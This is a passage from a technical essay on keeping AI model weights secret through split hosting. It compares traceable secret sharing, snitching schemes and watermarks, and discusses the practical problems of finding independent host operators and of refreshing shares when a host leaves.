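Two hosts can add their shares, 50 and 59, on an offline computer while the service keeps running normally. The sum modulo 97 is 12, the same number the owner started with, so it doesn't identify the hosts. Even if a share turns up for sale, the owner would struggle to prove in court that the host leaked it, because the owner created the share and could have leaked it to frame the host.

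Goyal and colleagues invented traceable secret sharing to catch servers that sell their shares. They consider a buyer who advertises for shares and asks each server to process its share before handing it over, to remove anything that identifies the seller. If the owner obtains the processed shares and the buyer's software, perhaps because the police seize them or the buyer resells them, the owner can identify at least one seller and produce evidence that a judge can check. A dishonest owner can't produce such evidence against an honest server, even with help from all the other servers.

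Later schemes are more practical. Shares in the 2021 scheme grow with the square of the secret's size, as Hoffmann notes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), consider servers that sell too few shares to rebuild the secret. Hoffmann explains that the buyer in their model has a "box" that contains the leaked shares and outputs the secret once someone supplies the missing ones. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025) drops the 2024 paper's assumption that the shares are valid and the shareholders honest. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, by Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), extends tracing to more general rules about who can rebuild the secret. Such a rule might require the owner's share as well as the hosts'.

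Tracing does not help when two hosts hold all the shares and collude. The 2021 scheme works only if rebuilding the secret takes at least four servers. More fundamentally, servers with enough shares can rebuild the secret and sell it instead of their shares. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) excludes such groups for the same reason. With two hosts, tracing could at most catch one that sells its share to a buyer who gets the other share elsewhere, for example by breaking into the second host.

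Computing on the shares makes tracing even harder, because the hosts could sell the numbers they see during a query. Goyal and colleagues have a version for servers that compute on secret data, which makes these intermediate numbers traceable too. But their guaranteed chance of identifying a seller falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A 13-billion-parameter model does at least 13 billion multiplications per token, so the guarantee is on the order of one in a billion, far below the 12.5% in the example above. The true chance could be higher, but an owner couldn't rely on that.

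*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski et al., 2024) addresses a case that tracing leaves out, in which the shareholders have enough shares to rebuild the secret. Trying to rebuild it produces proof of misconduct that a participant can use against the others, so each colluder risks being reported by its partners. The scheme assumes that some computations are easy on one machine but impractical for several machines that distrust each other. Split inference requires shares that two such machines can compute on continuously, and the ordinary shares used for this can be combined with a single addition. Snitching therefore looks better suited to a stored backup of the weights than to a running model.

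More simply, an owner that uses several pairs of hosts could give each pair a slightly different version of the model, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the pair it came from. Refael and colleagues point out that watermarks of this general kind help establish ownership but don't stop anyone from using the copy. The hosts could also say, perhaps truthfully, that someone had broken into both of them.

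### Finding independent operators

Many organisations could run an aggregation server. ISRG estimates that a busy Helper costs about $2,000 a month in cloud charges, which a charity or public agency can afford. The National Cancer Institute ran a server for the COVID-19 system without needing its own data centre.

The two operators need different cloud companies, and Geoghegan describes how awkward this was. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times to read a file on Google's, and a mistake in any of the settings could have left a security hole. Testing was difficult because the organisations had no common release process, or even a shared calendar. By design, the cryptography also made corrupted intermediate results look exactly like valid ones. DAP reduces the problem of access between clouds by having the servers communicate through ordinary web requests, whichever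 cloud they use.

Split hosting would face these difficulties with far fewer candidate hosts. If SIGMA's slowdown applied to a service that normally needs 1,000 graphics processors, each host would need about 60,000, not counting preprocessing. Only a few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have that many. Some of them develop competing models or have invested in companies that do, so they have their own reasons to want the weights.

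The hosts may also use the same suppliers. For example, two hosts with the same make of processor probably run drivers from the same manufacturer. The owner could choose hosts with different chips. Their results would still match because modular arithmetic is exact, but someone would have to write and maintain software for each type of chip.

The hosts also have to be close together, which usually puts them under the same courts and government. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between hosts 100 kilometres apart takes at least one millisecond. With 7,000 rounds of messages per token, those hosts would spend at least seven seconds per token waiting, and hosts on opposite sides of the Atlantic would spend about seven minutes. Aggregators don't have this constraint and can operate in different countries.

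### When an operator leaves

If a Helper's operator withdraws, the software maker can start a new task with another organisation. Devices then encrypt new reports with the new Helper's key. The new Helper can't read reports meant for the old one, so the statistics may have a gap of a few days. The old operator may have kept its shares of earlier reports, but these are useless if the Leader deleted its own shares on time.

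A departing model host can keep a copy of its share, which remains useful for as long as the model is worth stealing. If the owner gave the same share to a replacement, the departing host could still combine its copy with the remaining host's share. The owner therefore has to split the weights again and, as with any share refresh, rely on the remaining host to erase its old share.

If the remaining host kept its old share and also leaves a year later, the two former hosts may hold matching shares. They no longer have the owner's business to lose, so the penalty for combining them is smaller than it was under contract. A host that goes bankrupt has even less to lose, and its creditors may sell the disks holding its share.

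An owner that holds one of the shares can avoid this problem by splitting the weights again with the new host when a host leaves, then erasing its own old share. The departing host's copy is then useless. This doesn't work in SLIP, because the host's part is a fixed piece of the model and not a random share. Every former host keeps a usable copy of that piece, and any of them could complete the model if the owner's 57-megabyte part leaked.
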